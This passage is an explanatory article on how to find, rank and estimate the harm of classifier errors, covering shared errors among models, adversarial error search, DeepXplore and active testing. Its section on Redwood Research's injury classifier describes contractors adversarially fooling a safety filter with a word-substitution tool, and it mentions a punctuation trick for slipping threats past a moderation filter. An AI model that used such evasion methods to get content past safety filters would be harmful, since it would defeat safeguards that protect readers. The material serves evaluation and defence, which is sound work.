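The four models were unanimous on only about 26 GPQA questions, and they were wrong on six of those, or nearly a quarter. But the panel's most common answer was wrong on about 125 GPQA questions, and the models disagreed on all but six of them. On MMLU-Pro, about a quarter of the panel's wrong answers were unanimous.

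Liu found that the shared GPQA errors came from every model applying a convention where it didn't fit, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Liu's formula for the rate of such errors multiplies the chance that all the models are wrong by the chance that they then all choose the same wrong answer. For example, if all four models are wrong on 30% of questions, and each then has a 70% chance of choosing the most tempting wrong option, they all choose it on 0.7⁴ × 30% ≈ 7% of questions.

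Models that all get a question wrong may still disagree on the answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what guessing would produce, to 100%.

Text classification in the social sciences is closer to comment moderation. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, measured how much different models' errors overlap by dividing the number of texts both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. On a set of tweets labelled civil or uncivil, the overlap between generative language models averaged 0.52, compared with about 0.13 if their errors were independent. On a dataset about threats, the overlap was 0.63, compared with 0.12. If two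 models make equally many errors, an overlap of 0.52 means that each shares about 68% of its errors with the other, so the 60% in the two-filter example is not extreme.

None of these studies weights errors by harm. Shared errors rank last when impact is measured by avoidability, since no comparable model avoided them, but they can still do a great deal of damage because switching to another model doesn't help the person affected. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them independently. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but a suitable applicant whom all the models underrate can't get a better result by applying elsewhere.

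### Disagreement over errors that hardly matter

Disagreement can also put trivial errors at the top of a list. One reason is that models tend to split on items that people find ambiguous. Another is predictive multiplicity, where several models with about the same error rate give conflicting answers on individual items.

For example, suppose the news site retrains Filter A from a different random starting point. The copy also has a 5% error rate, but the two versions disagree on 200 comments. Since their error rates are equal and there are only two classes, each version must be right on 100 of those comments. The original's 100 errors on those comments look avoidable because the copy classified the same comments correctly. But switching to the copy would fix them and introduce 100 others.

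The site can partly separate arbitrary differences from real weaknesses by training more copies. If nine out of ten copies classify a comment correctly, the original's error was due to chance, and a vote among the copies would fix it. If only five do, this kind of filter gets that comment right about half the time, and the comment may well be borderline.

Wrong labels can mislead in a similar way. If the target is right but its peers repeat a mistake in the reference label, the target's correct answer will look like an error that only the target made. This is most likely when the peers learned from data with the same labelling mistakes.

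In the 2026 computer-vision paper *Consensus vs. Controversy*, Lee looked for the images on which 12 classifiers disagreed most. The classifiers came from three families of network design and averaged about 80% accuracy, and Lee ran them on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families, and the most controversial tenth of the images accounted for most of the divergence between families. Disagreement was 4.46 times as high on controversial images as on consensus images, but Lee had sorted the images by disagreement, and sorting by any measure that varies would give a ratio above 1 for that measure.

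Lee's basic measure of how "controversial" an image is uses the spread in the models' confidence in their own top answers, whether or not those answers agree. The spread is zero if six models answer "car" and six answer "bus", all with a confidence of 0.9, but large if all 12 answer "car" with confidences from 0.3 to 1. Lee also tried measures that compare the answers themselves. A spread in confidence doesn't measure impact in any of the four senses, and an image with a high score may not involve an error.

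Few of the controversial images are misclassified by all the models. The supplement to *Consensus vs. Controversy* reports that for 89.68% of these images, at least one of the 12 models was right, so all 12 were wrong on about 10%. But the supplement also gives this share as 1.0%, which contradicts the first figure. The two would be consistent if 1.0% were a share of all the images and the controversial group were the most controversial tenth of them.

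About 7.3% of the images in the dataset were misclassified by every model. The controversial group contains about 14% of these images if it is the top tenth of the dataset, or about 28% if it is the top fifth, as the supplement defines it elsewhere. Somebody who reviewed only the controversial images would therefore miss at least 70% of the errors that all the models share.

Some of those apparent errors may come from wrong labels. Lee flagged 2,271 images, or 4.5% of the dataset, as possible labelling mistakes because at least 80% of the models agreed on an answer other than the label, with an average confidence of at least 0.6. Few of these were also controversial. The flags are only suspicions, because a person has to check the image to tell a wrong label from a shared error.

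Wrong labels are common enough to explain many of the flags. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimate that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. When they used a different automatic method to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets, people confirmed an average of 51% of the flags. If the same rate applied to Lee's list, about 1,160 of the labels would be wrong and about 1,110 would not. Ranking by disagreement keeps most such images off the list, so reviewers spend less time on labelling mistakes but also miss genuine shared errors.

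### Confident errors that one model makes alone

Disagreement is most useful for high-confidence errors that the peers don't share. Gorbett and Jana tested a surprise score designed for this case. The score is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a second model gives to each word or piece of a word in the target's answer. If the target answers "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model gives that answer a probability of 0.01, the score is 100. If the probability is 0.5, the score is 2.

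Gorbett and Jana sorted the answers to the MMLU knowledge questions into five equal groups by surprise. The target's accuracy was 74 percentage points higher in the least surprising group than in the most surprising one. Sorting by the target's own uncertainty gave a difference of only 23 points.

In one test on trivia questions, the second model's average surprise was 18 times as high when only the target model was wrong as in all other cases, while the target's own uncertainty was 1.6 times as high. On school maths problems, the ratios were about 3 and 1.4. The other cases include questions that both models got wrong, so the surprise score does little to detect shared errors. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct worked much worse than measuring its surprise, and was barely better than chance on MMLU.

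The score estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, not how much the error matters. Gorbett and Jana open with examples of harmful confident errors, such as a medical assistant that gives the wrong drug interaction, but they tested general knowledge and maths questions and gave every error the same weight.

It is also unclear how well the method works for the strongest models. The largest model tested has only 8 billion parameters, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the target. Anyone checking one of the best current models has only equal or weaker models to compare it with. The score can also penalize a correct answer for unexpected wording.

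### Choosing more varied peers

Models with similar training make similar mistakes, and choosing peers from different developers reduces this overlap only a little. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of different sizes from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families.

A different kind of model can reveal more of these shared errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also tested RoBERTa, an older and much smaller network, after training it on labelled examples of each task. Its error overlap with the generative models was only 0.24 on the tweets and 0.27 on the threat data. RoBERTa correctly classified 182 of the 298 tweets that all five generative models in the comparison got wrong.

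The benefit varied widely between classes. In the threat data, RoBERTa recovered more than half of the "yes" texts that all five generative models had missed, but only one of 44 in the "unclear" class. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that in cases like this the problem may be the class definitions rather than the models.

A single unusual peer can't outvote five similar models, but developers looking for errors can treat its disagreement as a reason to check. This produces false alarms, particularly if the peer is less accurate. Suppose the site adds a third filter with a 15% error rate, which correctly classifies 180 of the 300 comments that the other two filters both get wrong but contradicts them on 1,320 of the 9,300 comments they both get right. People would have to read 1,500 comments to find the 180 errors, a success rate of 12%. If they read random comments on which the original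 filters agree, about 3% would be errors, so the third filter makes the search about four times as efficient. The other 120 shared errors would still be hidden.

### Checking items on which all models agree

Comparing a classifier with its peers doesn't show how many errors they all share, whichever peers are chosen. To find out, people have to check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

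With the original two filters, there are 9,600 such comments, including 300 errors. A random sample of 200 should contain about six errors, enough to show that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer and to estimate roughly how many errors the filters share. If the sample contained none, the site could be about 95% confident that the error rate among these comments was below 1.5%, which would still allow up to 144 errors.

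Spot checks are much less likely to find the worst of these errors. If 30 of the 300 shared errors are missed threats, a sample of 200 has a better than even chance of containing none of them. As with error categories, the site could improve its chances by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm, such as from comments that name a person and mention a place.

The number of checks should also depend on the task. Judging by Liu's results, a unanimous panel needs little checking on competition maths and a lot on graduate science. The site can't know beforehand which of these its comments resemble, so it would make sense to start with a small random sample and read more if the sample contains errors.

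Another language model could do the checking more cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Such a judge is likely to approve the errors that the spot check is meant to find, so people need to check at least part of the sample themselves.

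## Active and adversarial search for serious errors

Random spot checks seldom find errors that are both serious and rare. Developers can instead use adversarial search, choosing or altering inputs to make the classifier fail. An error found this way means something different from one at the top of a ranking.

### Ranking a pool and searching for the worst case

Someone who ranks errors starts with a fixed pool of items *D*, such as the news site's 10,000 comments, and sorts the ones that the classifier got wrong:

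ranking = the items *x* in *D* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*), sorted by impact(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer and *y*(*x*) is the correct one. Someone who searches starts with a set *A* of allowed inputs, which can include comments that nobody has ever written:

worst input = the *x* in *A* that maximizes loss(*f*(*x*), *y*(*x*))

If the pool is a random sample of the site's comments, every error in the ranking happened in ordinary use. The worst input in *A*, however, may never occur in ordinary use. If *A* contains every possible comment of up to 500 characters, the worst one could be a string that no reader would ever post. Enlarging *A* can also only make the worst input worse or leave it unchanged, even though ordinary use stays the same.

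The errors a search returns also depend on the choice of loss. A standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, so it grows with the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. If the filter gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 for a mild insult and 0.4 for a death threat, the losses are 4.6 and 0.9, and the search returns the insult. It would return the threat only if the site weighted each loss by the seriousness of the error and gave a missed threat more than about five times the weight of a missed insult.

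### Hunting for high-confidence errors

According to *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020), the first searches for high-confidence errors relied on people. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid participants for each high-confidence error they found. The participants chose items they thought the classifier might misclassify.

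Later methods choose items from an unlabelled pool for a person to label. In two-class tasks, they usually count an answer as high-confidence if its probability is above 65%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) grouped similar items into clusters and used a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which samples more from clusters that have already produced errors. Their method gives every high-confidence error the same value, minus the cost of labelling.

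Bansal and Weld (2018) worried that such a search would keep returning to one rich pocket of similar errors. They therefore valued a set of errors by how much of the pool it covers:

utility = sum over all items *x* in the pool of confidence(*x*) × cover(*x*)

The closer an item is to an error the search has found, the higher its coverage. Finding an error among many confident predictions is therefore valuable, but finding a second error right beside it adds little.

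Neither measure allows for the errors that people should expect anyway. If a classifier's confidence scores are accurate, 30% of its answers at 70% confidence are wrong. A person who checks 50 such answers and finds 15 errors has learned nothing that the scores didn't already show. Maurer and Bennette (2019) proposed the standardized discovery ratio (SDR) to correct for this:

SDR = number of errors found ÷ sum of (1 − confidence) over the items checked

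Finding 15 errors among those 50 answers gives an SDR of 1, and finding 30 gives an SDR of 2.

By this measure, the earlier searches did little better than random sampling. Bennette and colleagues tested them on three image classifiers. On two, the methods of Lakkaraju and of Bansal and Weld had an SDR of about 1. On the third they reached nearly 2, but so did random sampling, because that classifier was overconfident in general. Bansal and Weld's method found many errors, but mostly by choosing less confident answers, which are wrong more often anyway. It also covered the pool no more evenly than random sampling.

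The alternative that Bennette and colleagues propose measures how easily a small change to an image flips the classifier's answer:

1. Alter each image until the classifier changes its answer, then shrink the alteration as far as possible.
2. Measure the average change per pixel.
3. Fit a curve that shows how large a change images typically need at each level of confidence.
4. Subtract the typical change from the actual one. The result is the image's adversarial distance.
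5. Ask a person to label the images with the lowest distances first.

For example, if images classified with 90% confidence typically need an average change of 4 brightness levels per pixel to change the classifier's answer, and one image needs only 1, its adversarial distance is −3. The classifier's answer for that image is less stable than its confidence suggests. The altered copy is used only to measure this distance. The person labels the original image, so any error they find is on a real photo.

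One of the three classifiers was trained to tell cats from dogs on a set of images without black cats. The first errors the search found were mostly photos of dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which the classifier had confidently labelled as cats. In one photo, the classifier seemed to base its answer on a light-coloured hand. Slightly altering the photo changed the answer to "dog", apparently because of the animal's dark nose. Bennette and colleagues suggest that such images flip easily because they contain good evidence for the correct answer as well as a misleading cue.

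After 20 labels, this search had found about four times as many errors on the cat and dog photos as the confidence scores implied. After 50 labels the ratio was still above 2, while the other methods stayed at about 1. These are averages over 1,000 runs, each on 2,000 images.

A search can have a high SDR even if it finds few errors. Among 50 answers at 98% confidence, one error is expected, so finding four gives an SDR of 4. Finding 15 errors among 50 answers at 70% confidence gives an SDR of only 1, because 15 are expected. The adversarial distance search found fewer errors than checking the least confident answers, but the errors it found were more surprising.

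In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) extended the method to other data with numerical features. They trained a neural network to imitate the target classifier's confidence, then used this imitation to work out how to alter each item. The SDR was about 2 for classifying speech sounds and about 1 for separating objective from subjective sentences, where the other methods fell below 1. On a yeast dataset, where the classifier was very overconfident, every method scored above 1 and adversarial distance scored highest. The method did not always find the most errors, and the researchers expect the imitation to work less well for data with many features.

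In both studies, the researchers planted weaknesses in the classifiers. They removed black cats from the training photos, turned the test photos grey, trained the classifier for too long, or skewed the training data in some other way. The discovery rates may be lower for a classifier whose errors have no such common cause.

Neither study measures harm. Bennette and colleagues justify the search by pointing to serious mistakes such as misdiagnoses, but a confident error on a dog photo harms no one. The site could use the method to find comments on which its filter is overconfident, but would then have to judge separately how much each error matters.

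### Predicting errors with a second model

Researchers can also use slightly altered images to train an error detector. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) train a "mentor" network to predict from an image whether another network, the "mentee", will classify it correctly. This prediction is the mentor's main output, whereas a peer model gives its own classification, which must then be compared with the mentee's.

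Mentors learned best from the mentee's results on images with tiny adversarial changes. Han and Zhang attribute this to such images lying close to the mentee's decision boundary, where they reveal most about how it classifies images.

The mentor's score is the average of its accuracy on images the mentee got right and its accuracy on images the mentee got wrong, so guessing scores 50%. The test images were ordinary ImageNet photos, photos with blur, noise and other distortions, and photos altered by four kinds of attack. The best mentor averaged 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the best alternative.

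On ordinary photos, however, the mentor scored 73.3%, while distrusting every answer with a confidence of 0.9 or less scored 78.7%. The mentor's advantage came mostly from the attacks. On ordinary images in a medical task, classifying tissue from colorectal cancer, the mentor scored 88.5% and the best alternative scored 85.3%.

Even a fairly accurate mentor would produce many false alarms on a classifier that is usually right. If a mentor were 73.3% accurate on both the 500 comments that Filter A gets wrong and the 9,500 it gets right, it would flag about 370 errors and 2,540 correct answers. About 13% of the flagged comments would be errors, compared with 5% of all comments.

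A mentor can detect shared errors, which is an advantage over comparing answers. Two mentees of different designs both misclassified 2,225 of the ordinary test photos, and a mentor trained on one of them predicted failure on 78.7% of these. But a mentor predicts only whether an answer is wrong and doesn't estimate the error's impact.

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict where a language model will fail before anyone writes the test question. They study questions that combine two things a model already knows. For example, a model might know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail when asked what year *1984*'s author was born.

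A language model represents each concept internally as a list of numbers, which defines a direction. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that two concepts interfere with each other if their directions are too similar. To calculate an interference score for a combination, they add up each direction's similarity to all the others, divide by the number of directions, and keep the highest result. Similarity is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two directions. For two concepts with one direction each, the score is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 0.25 if they are 60 degrees apart.

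Lu and colleagues grouped two-step questions by interference score and found that groups with higher scores had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855 for the language model Llama-3.2-3B. The score also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. It beat the baseline for every language on Llama-3.2-3B, but not for Chinese on the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

The score could save a lot of work when the set of possible inputs is large. Testing 1,000 facts in 20 languages requires 20,000 questions, and testers can use the score to choose which ones to translate first. All the language models tested were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The score also ranks combinations by how likely the model is to fail, so a trivial mistake in a difficult combination would rank above a dangerous mistake in a slightly easier one.

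### Photographs that fool a classifier

A developer can also collect many real items and keep only those that a classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photos.

To build the test set in "Natural Adversarial Examples", researchers downloaded photos of 200 kinds of object and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photo. They discarded a photo if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear, to add variety, and chose clear photos by hand. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photos, for example. The network filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and people selected 80 of those.

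Hendrycks and colleagues chose very different classes for the collection, because mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is more serious than confusing two similar breeds of terrier. Errors on these photos also matter because most of the photos are clear to people, who classify about 90% of them correctly.

The photos that ResNet-50 misclassified were also hard for other networks. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got only about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers at the time usually got at least 90% right on standard photos of the same 200 classes. The 2% does not represent accuracy in ordinary use, because the selection removed nearly all the photos that a similar network could recognize.

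Comparing models' predictions would miss many of their errors on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues report that VGG16BN and ResNet34, two of the networks in their competition, gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the dataset's 7,500 photos (42%). The MAD procedure could not select any of those photos for this pair because the two networks agreed on them.

Filtering for failure is the better way to find obvious mistakes that a whole generation of models makes, because it doesn't exclude errors the models share.

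### Altering inputs until models disagree

Software engineers have long used disagreement to find faults in ordinary programs. In differential testing, they give the same input to several programs that should produce the same output, and investigate any differences in the outputs. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes this as a substitute for an oracle, which is a source of correct answers.

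*DeepXplore* (2017) applied the idea to neural networks. MAD selects existing photos, but this method alters an input in order to create a disagreement. In simplified form, it looks for the altered input *x* that maximizes:

disagreement(*x*) + *λ* × neuron coverage(*x*)

The weight *λ* balances the two goals. A neuron, one of the small computing units in a network, counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold (*RobOT*, 2021). Rewarding coverage encourages tests that activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not, much as software testers try to run every line of a program.

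The search uses gradient ascent. It repeatedly calculates which small changes to the input would raise the total, then makes them. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting or an object that blocks part of the view. The resulting inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% more than inputs from standard adversarial attacks.

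Higher coverage means the tests are more varied, but the errors they find aren't necessarily more serious. Like other methods based on disagreement, this one ignores the consequences of errors and misses any that all the networks share.

### Rare failures and the injury classifier

A 2022 experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, shows how differently a classifier can perform on ordinary inputs and under deliberate attack. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to filter a language model's continuations of short stories, rejecting any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. They counted a missed injury as a catastrophic failure, although the stories were harmless fiction used only as a test case.

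To make failures rare, the researchers set the filter to reject every continuation with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.17%. This also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. In a random test of 100,033 story excerpts with continuations, the initial classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained injuries. It accepted about 72,700 in all, so about 0.003% of the accepted continuations were failures, and a person reading them at random would need to read about 36,000 on average to find one.

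People who tried to fool the classifier found failures much faster. Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to write one by hand, and 13 minutes with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the injury score.

The two results are compatible because they describe different sets of inputs. The contractors could write both the story and its continuation, including sentences the language model would almost never produce. The thresholds may also have differed. While collecting failures for training, Ziegler and colleagues counted any injury scored below 5% as a failure, a much looser threshold than the 0.17% they used in the random test.

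They then trained the classifier on the failures, which doubled the time needed to find another, to 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without. On the random test, the final classifier still missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. The best and worst of their four classifiers differed by only one miss, far too small a difference to show whether training had changed the ordinary failure rate.

The failures also seemed to get milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten failures per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and gave lower scores to those from the later classifiers. The worst failure from the initial classifier implied that a character had lost his only hand, while the worst from the final one implied that a character's father had died at some earlier time.

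This was weak evidence that only mild failures remained. Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), published a correction in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. After the paper came out, a member of the team took about 40 minutes with the tool to find a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass even the strict filter.

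The contractors had mostly found borderline cases because the researchers had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that is to make the injury vague, for example by hinting that someone slit a person's throat the day before. dmz concludes that rewarding contractors for severe failures would have given the team a better chance of eliminating the worst ones.

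He also says the original announcement was too positive, because training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated severe failures. He suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks.

### When a found error points to likely harm

Whether an error found by search is likely to do harm depends on its consequences and on where the input came from. An unaltered item from the classifier's ordinary work shows that the error does happen, and it is stronger evidence if it belongs to a common group. The pale dogs belong to such a group, since many dogs have light fur, and a developer can easily collect more photos of them to check whether the classifier usually gets them wrong. If it does, the search has uncovered a frequent error. The search's own discovery rate doesn't measure that frequency, because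 the search selected items that were likely to be errors.

When a tester has to construct an input to make a classifier fail, the impact of that error depends on whether users have a reason to construct it too. Suppose a tester finds that the news site's filter keeps any threat with a full stop between the letters. The trick may not appear in any of the 10,000 sampled comments, but people who want to post threats will experiment, and the trick will spread once one of them succeeds. For such a site, the 13 minutes that Redwood's contractors needed would be alarming. A story generator's outputs aren't designed to get injuries past its filter, so if users aren't trying to do so either, the ordinary failure rate of 0.003% is a better guide to the harm the filter's errors will do.

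The developer should also check whether the error depends on the input's strange wording. The sentence about exploding eyes continues with a jumble of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, produced by repeatedly substituting words to lower the score. If the classifier catches the same death in a normally written sentence, the example shows only that a severe failure exists. If it misses that sentence too, people could run into the error without trying.

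An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a classifier is safe, particularly if the searchers had a different goal. Redwood's contractors spent months writing examples that the classifier got wrong, and most of these described vague injuries. A colleague who set out to find a severe failure found one in less than an hour.

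## What a ranked list of errors can say about total harm

Ranking and searching both produce lists of individual errors. The news site may also want to know the total harm from Filter A's errors, for instance to decide whether to keep the filter. With made-up weights of 1 for a borderline error and 10 for a clear-cut one, the total is 950 per 10,000 comments. But the site would have to read all 10,000 to calculate that figure, so in practice it has to estimate the total from far fewer.

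### Why the top of a ranking is not a sample

Suppose again that Filters A and B disagree on 400 comments, and that each is wrong on 200 of them. If Filter A's 200 errors include 45 of its 50 clear-cut ones, their total harm is 45 × 10 + 155 = 605, or about 1.5 per comment across the 400. Someone who read only these comments and applied that average to all 10,000 would estimate a total harm of about 15,000, which is 16 times the true figure. The list also leaves out the 300 errors that both filters make.

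Selecting the items a classifier is least sure of causes a similar distortion. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out that such items tend to be harder than average, and their experiments confirm that the unadjusted mean error on them clearly overestimates the classifier's overall error. Madani, Pennock and Flake found the same effect with training data in *Co-Validation*. They trained classifiers on deliberately difficult examples for tasks such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts, and error estimates based on those examples were too high for ordinary posts.

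Chance can also move items up a ranking. Suppose 1,000 toxic comments are equally clear, and each annotator has an 80% chance of voting "toxic" on each. With ten annotators, a typical comment gets an 8–2 vote, which gives it an impact of 1.10 under Kang and Mussmann's formula. About 107 comments will get a 10–0 vote by chance, which gives them an impact of 2.40. If the filter misses all 1,000, those 107 rank first, although missing them is no worse than missing the others.

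Wrong labels also collect at the top of the ranked list, because a confident correct answer looks like a confident error when the label is wrong. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) checked the movie-review sentences on which a language model seemed to do worst. Of the 45 sentences where the model gave the stored label a probability below about 0.7%, 75% were mislabeled. Of the 136 sentences where that probability was below 5%, 67% were mislabeled.

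One remedy is to have experts recheck labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method that chooses which labels to recheck by predicting likely corrections. The method usually reached its target precision with substantially fewer checks than comparable methods.

### Why a plain random sample finds too little

A random sample avoids the selection problem but contains few serious errors. If the site reads 500 of the 10,000 comments at random, it should expect to find 25 of Filter A's errors, of which only 2.5 are clear-cut.

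Each comment in the sample stands for 20, so each clear-cut error found adds 200 to the estimated total harm. The site has about an 8% chance of finding no clear-cut errors, which would give an estimate near 450, and about a 10% chance of finding five or more, which would give roughly 1,450 or higher. The estimate is right on average, but its standard error, a measure of how far it typically falls from the truth, is about 320.

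### Dividing each cost by its chance of selection

The site can keep the random selection but give likely serious errors a better chance of being in the sample. It records each comment's chance, then divides every cost it finds by that chance:

estimated total cost = sum over the selected comments of (cost ÷ chance of selection)

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a form of inverse-probability weighting. A comment with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times, to make up for similar comments that the site didn't review.

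The estimate is right on average because each comment's average contribution equals its harm. A comment with harm *c* and chance *π* of being selected contributes *c* ÷ *π* if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is *π* × (*c* ÷ *π*) = *c*. These averages add up to the true total. This holds even if the score used to set the chances is poor, as long as every possible error has some chance of selection and the site sets each comment's chance without using its correct label.

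Here is an example with four comments:

| Comment | Chance of selection | Cost | Contribution if selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

The true total is 12. The site estimates 12.5 if it selects comments 1 and 3, and 7 if it selects comments 2 and 4. The average estimate over all possible selections is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 12.

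Suppose comment 4 is a clear-cut error with a harm of 10, but its score doesn't reflect this. The true total is then 21, but comment 4 adds 50 to the estimate whenever the site selects it. The estimate is at most 14.5 four times in five and at least 50 the other time. The estimates still average 21, although none is close to that. If comment 4 had only a 0.01 chance of being selected, it would add 1,000 when selected.

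### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues used this kind of weighting to estimate a classifier's average loss from few labels, an approach they named active testing. Ideally, each item's chance of selection is proportional to its loss. In the original four-comment example, the site could draw a single comment, with chances of 10/12, 1/12, 0 and 1/12. Whichever comment it drew, the comment's loss divided by its chance of selection would be exactly 12, the total loss.

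Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues predict them with a surrogate, a second model that estimates the correct answer. With a standard loss, the predicted loss is high where the surrogate and the target classifier disagree. Active testing is therefore similar to ranking by disagreement, except that it draws items at random instead of taking the items at the top of the list.

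They draw items one at a time, without replacement, and average the weighted losses. If the pool has *N* items and the budget is *M* labels, the loss on the *m*th item gets this weight:

weight = 1 + (*N* − *M*) ÷ (*N* − *m*) × (1 ÷ ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

Here *q* is the chance of drawing that item at that step. If all remaining items are equally likely, *q* is 1 ÷ (*N* − *m* + 1), every weight is 1, and the result is an ordinary average. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum chance for every item, which limits how large a weight can become.

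On image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on the most complex one. The surrogate had to differ from the target model to work well. For a neural network trained on just 250 pictures of clothing, the best surrogate was a set of decision trees that took little compute. Sampling by the network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling.

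Berrada and colleagues extended the method to language models that classify text. A small model with a few labelled examples in its prompt could serve as the surrogate that guides the testing of a model ten times as large, and the estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling. The method failed once, on the movie-review dataset that contained wrong labels. The surrogate was as large as the target and presumably gave the same correct answers with high confidence. Mislabelled sentences would then have had a tiny chance of selection and a very large weight in the estimate. A smaller surrogate worked well on the same data, and removing the 136 suspicious sentences fixed the problem for the larger one.

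Large weights are also a problem when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighting individual questions then did no better than random sampling, because the surrogate often gave a low chance to questions the target found difficult. They instead sort questions into five groups by how much a smaller model's answers vary, and sample at random within each group. A single badly scored question can't get a huge weight of its own this way. The number of labels for each group approximates a classic rule, Neyman allocation:

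labels for a group ∝ number of items in the group × standard deviation of their losses

This needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, a much smaller reduction than in the image experiments. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which develops its own adaptive method, also cites an analysis arguing that uniform sampling may be competitive.

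For Filter A, Neyman allocation puts most of the labels on comments that look unlikely to be errors. Harm varies about 11 times as much among the 400 disputed comments as among the other 9,600, but the undisputed group is 24 times as large. The rule therefore assigns 154 of 500 labels to disputed comments and 346 to the rest. The site should then expect to find about 17 clear-cut errors instead of 2.5, and the standard error of the estimated total harm falls from about 320 to about 165. The site would first need a small pilot sample to estimate how much the harm varies.

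### Comparing two models

If the site only wants to know whether Filter B would do less harm than Filter A, it can ignore every comment on which they agree. Two filters that give the same answer on a comment incur the same cost, whatever the correct answer is. So:

A's total cost − B's total cost = A's cost on disputed comments − B's cost on disputed comments

Filter A's errors on the 400 disputed comments have a total harm of 605. Filter B makes 200 errors on those comments, all borderline in this example, so their total harm is 200. The difference is 405, the same as 950 − 545. The site can calculate this difference exactly by reading the 400 disputed comments, without reading the other 9,600.

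In *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer derived the best way to sample cases for comparing two models, which concentrates on cases where the models disagree. This method cut the labelling effort needed to pick the better model by 70% to 90%. For classifiers, sampling at random from the disagreements worked almost as well.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns the idea into a procedure for deciding whether to replace a model with an updated version. The operator first chooses a tolerance, such as a one-point drop in accuracy. Both models then run on incoming items, and the procedure has two stages:

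1. **Count disagreements without labelling anything.** The update can't lower accuracy by more than the disagreement rate. If the upper confidence limit on that rate is below the tolerance, the operator can accept the update.
2. **Otherwise, label some of the disputed items.** The operator selects them at random with known chances and divides each difference in loss by the item's chance. The operator accepts the update once the upper confidence limit on the average difference is below the tolerance, and rejects it once the lower limit is above zero.

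If the error budget is 5%, the chance of ever reaching a false verdict is at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every item and stops as soon as a verdict appears. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for repeated checking. Any rule can set each item's chance of selection, even one based on another model's bad guesses, as long as that chance stays above a fixed minimum and doesn't depend on the item's correct label. A site that labelled comments because users had complained about the filter's decision would break the second condition.

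Balachandran also proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed. The proof compares two cases with the same items and the same answers from each model. In the first, each model is right on half of the disputed items. In the second, the update is wrong slightly more often, which lowers accuracy by the tolerance, *ε*. Only labels on disputed items can distinguish the two cases, and the imbalance among those items is *ε* ÷ *ρ*, where *ρ* is the disagreement rate.

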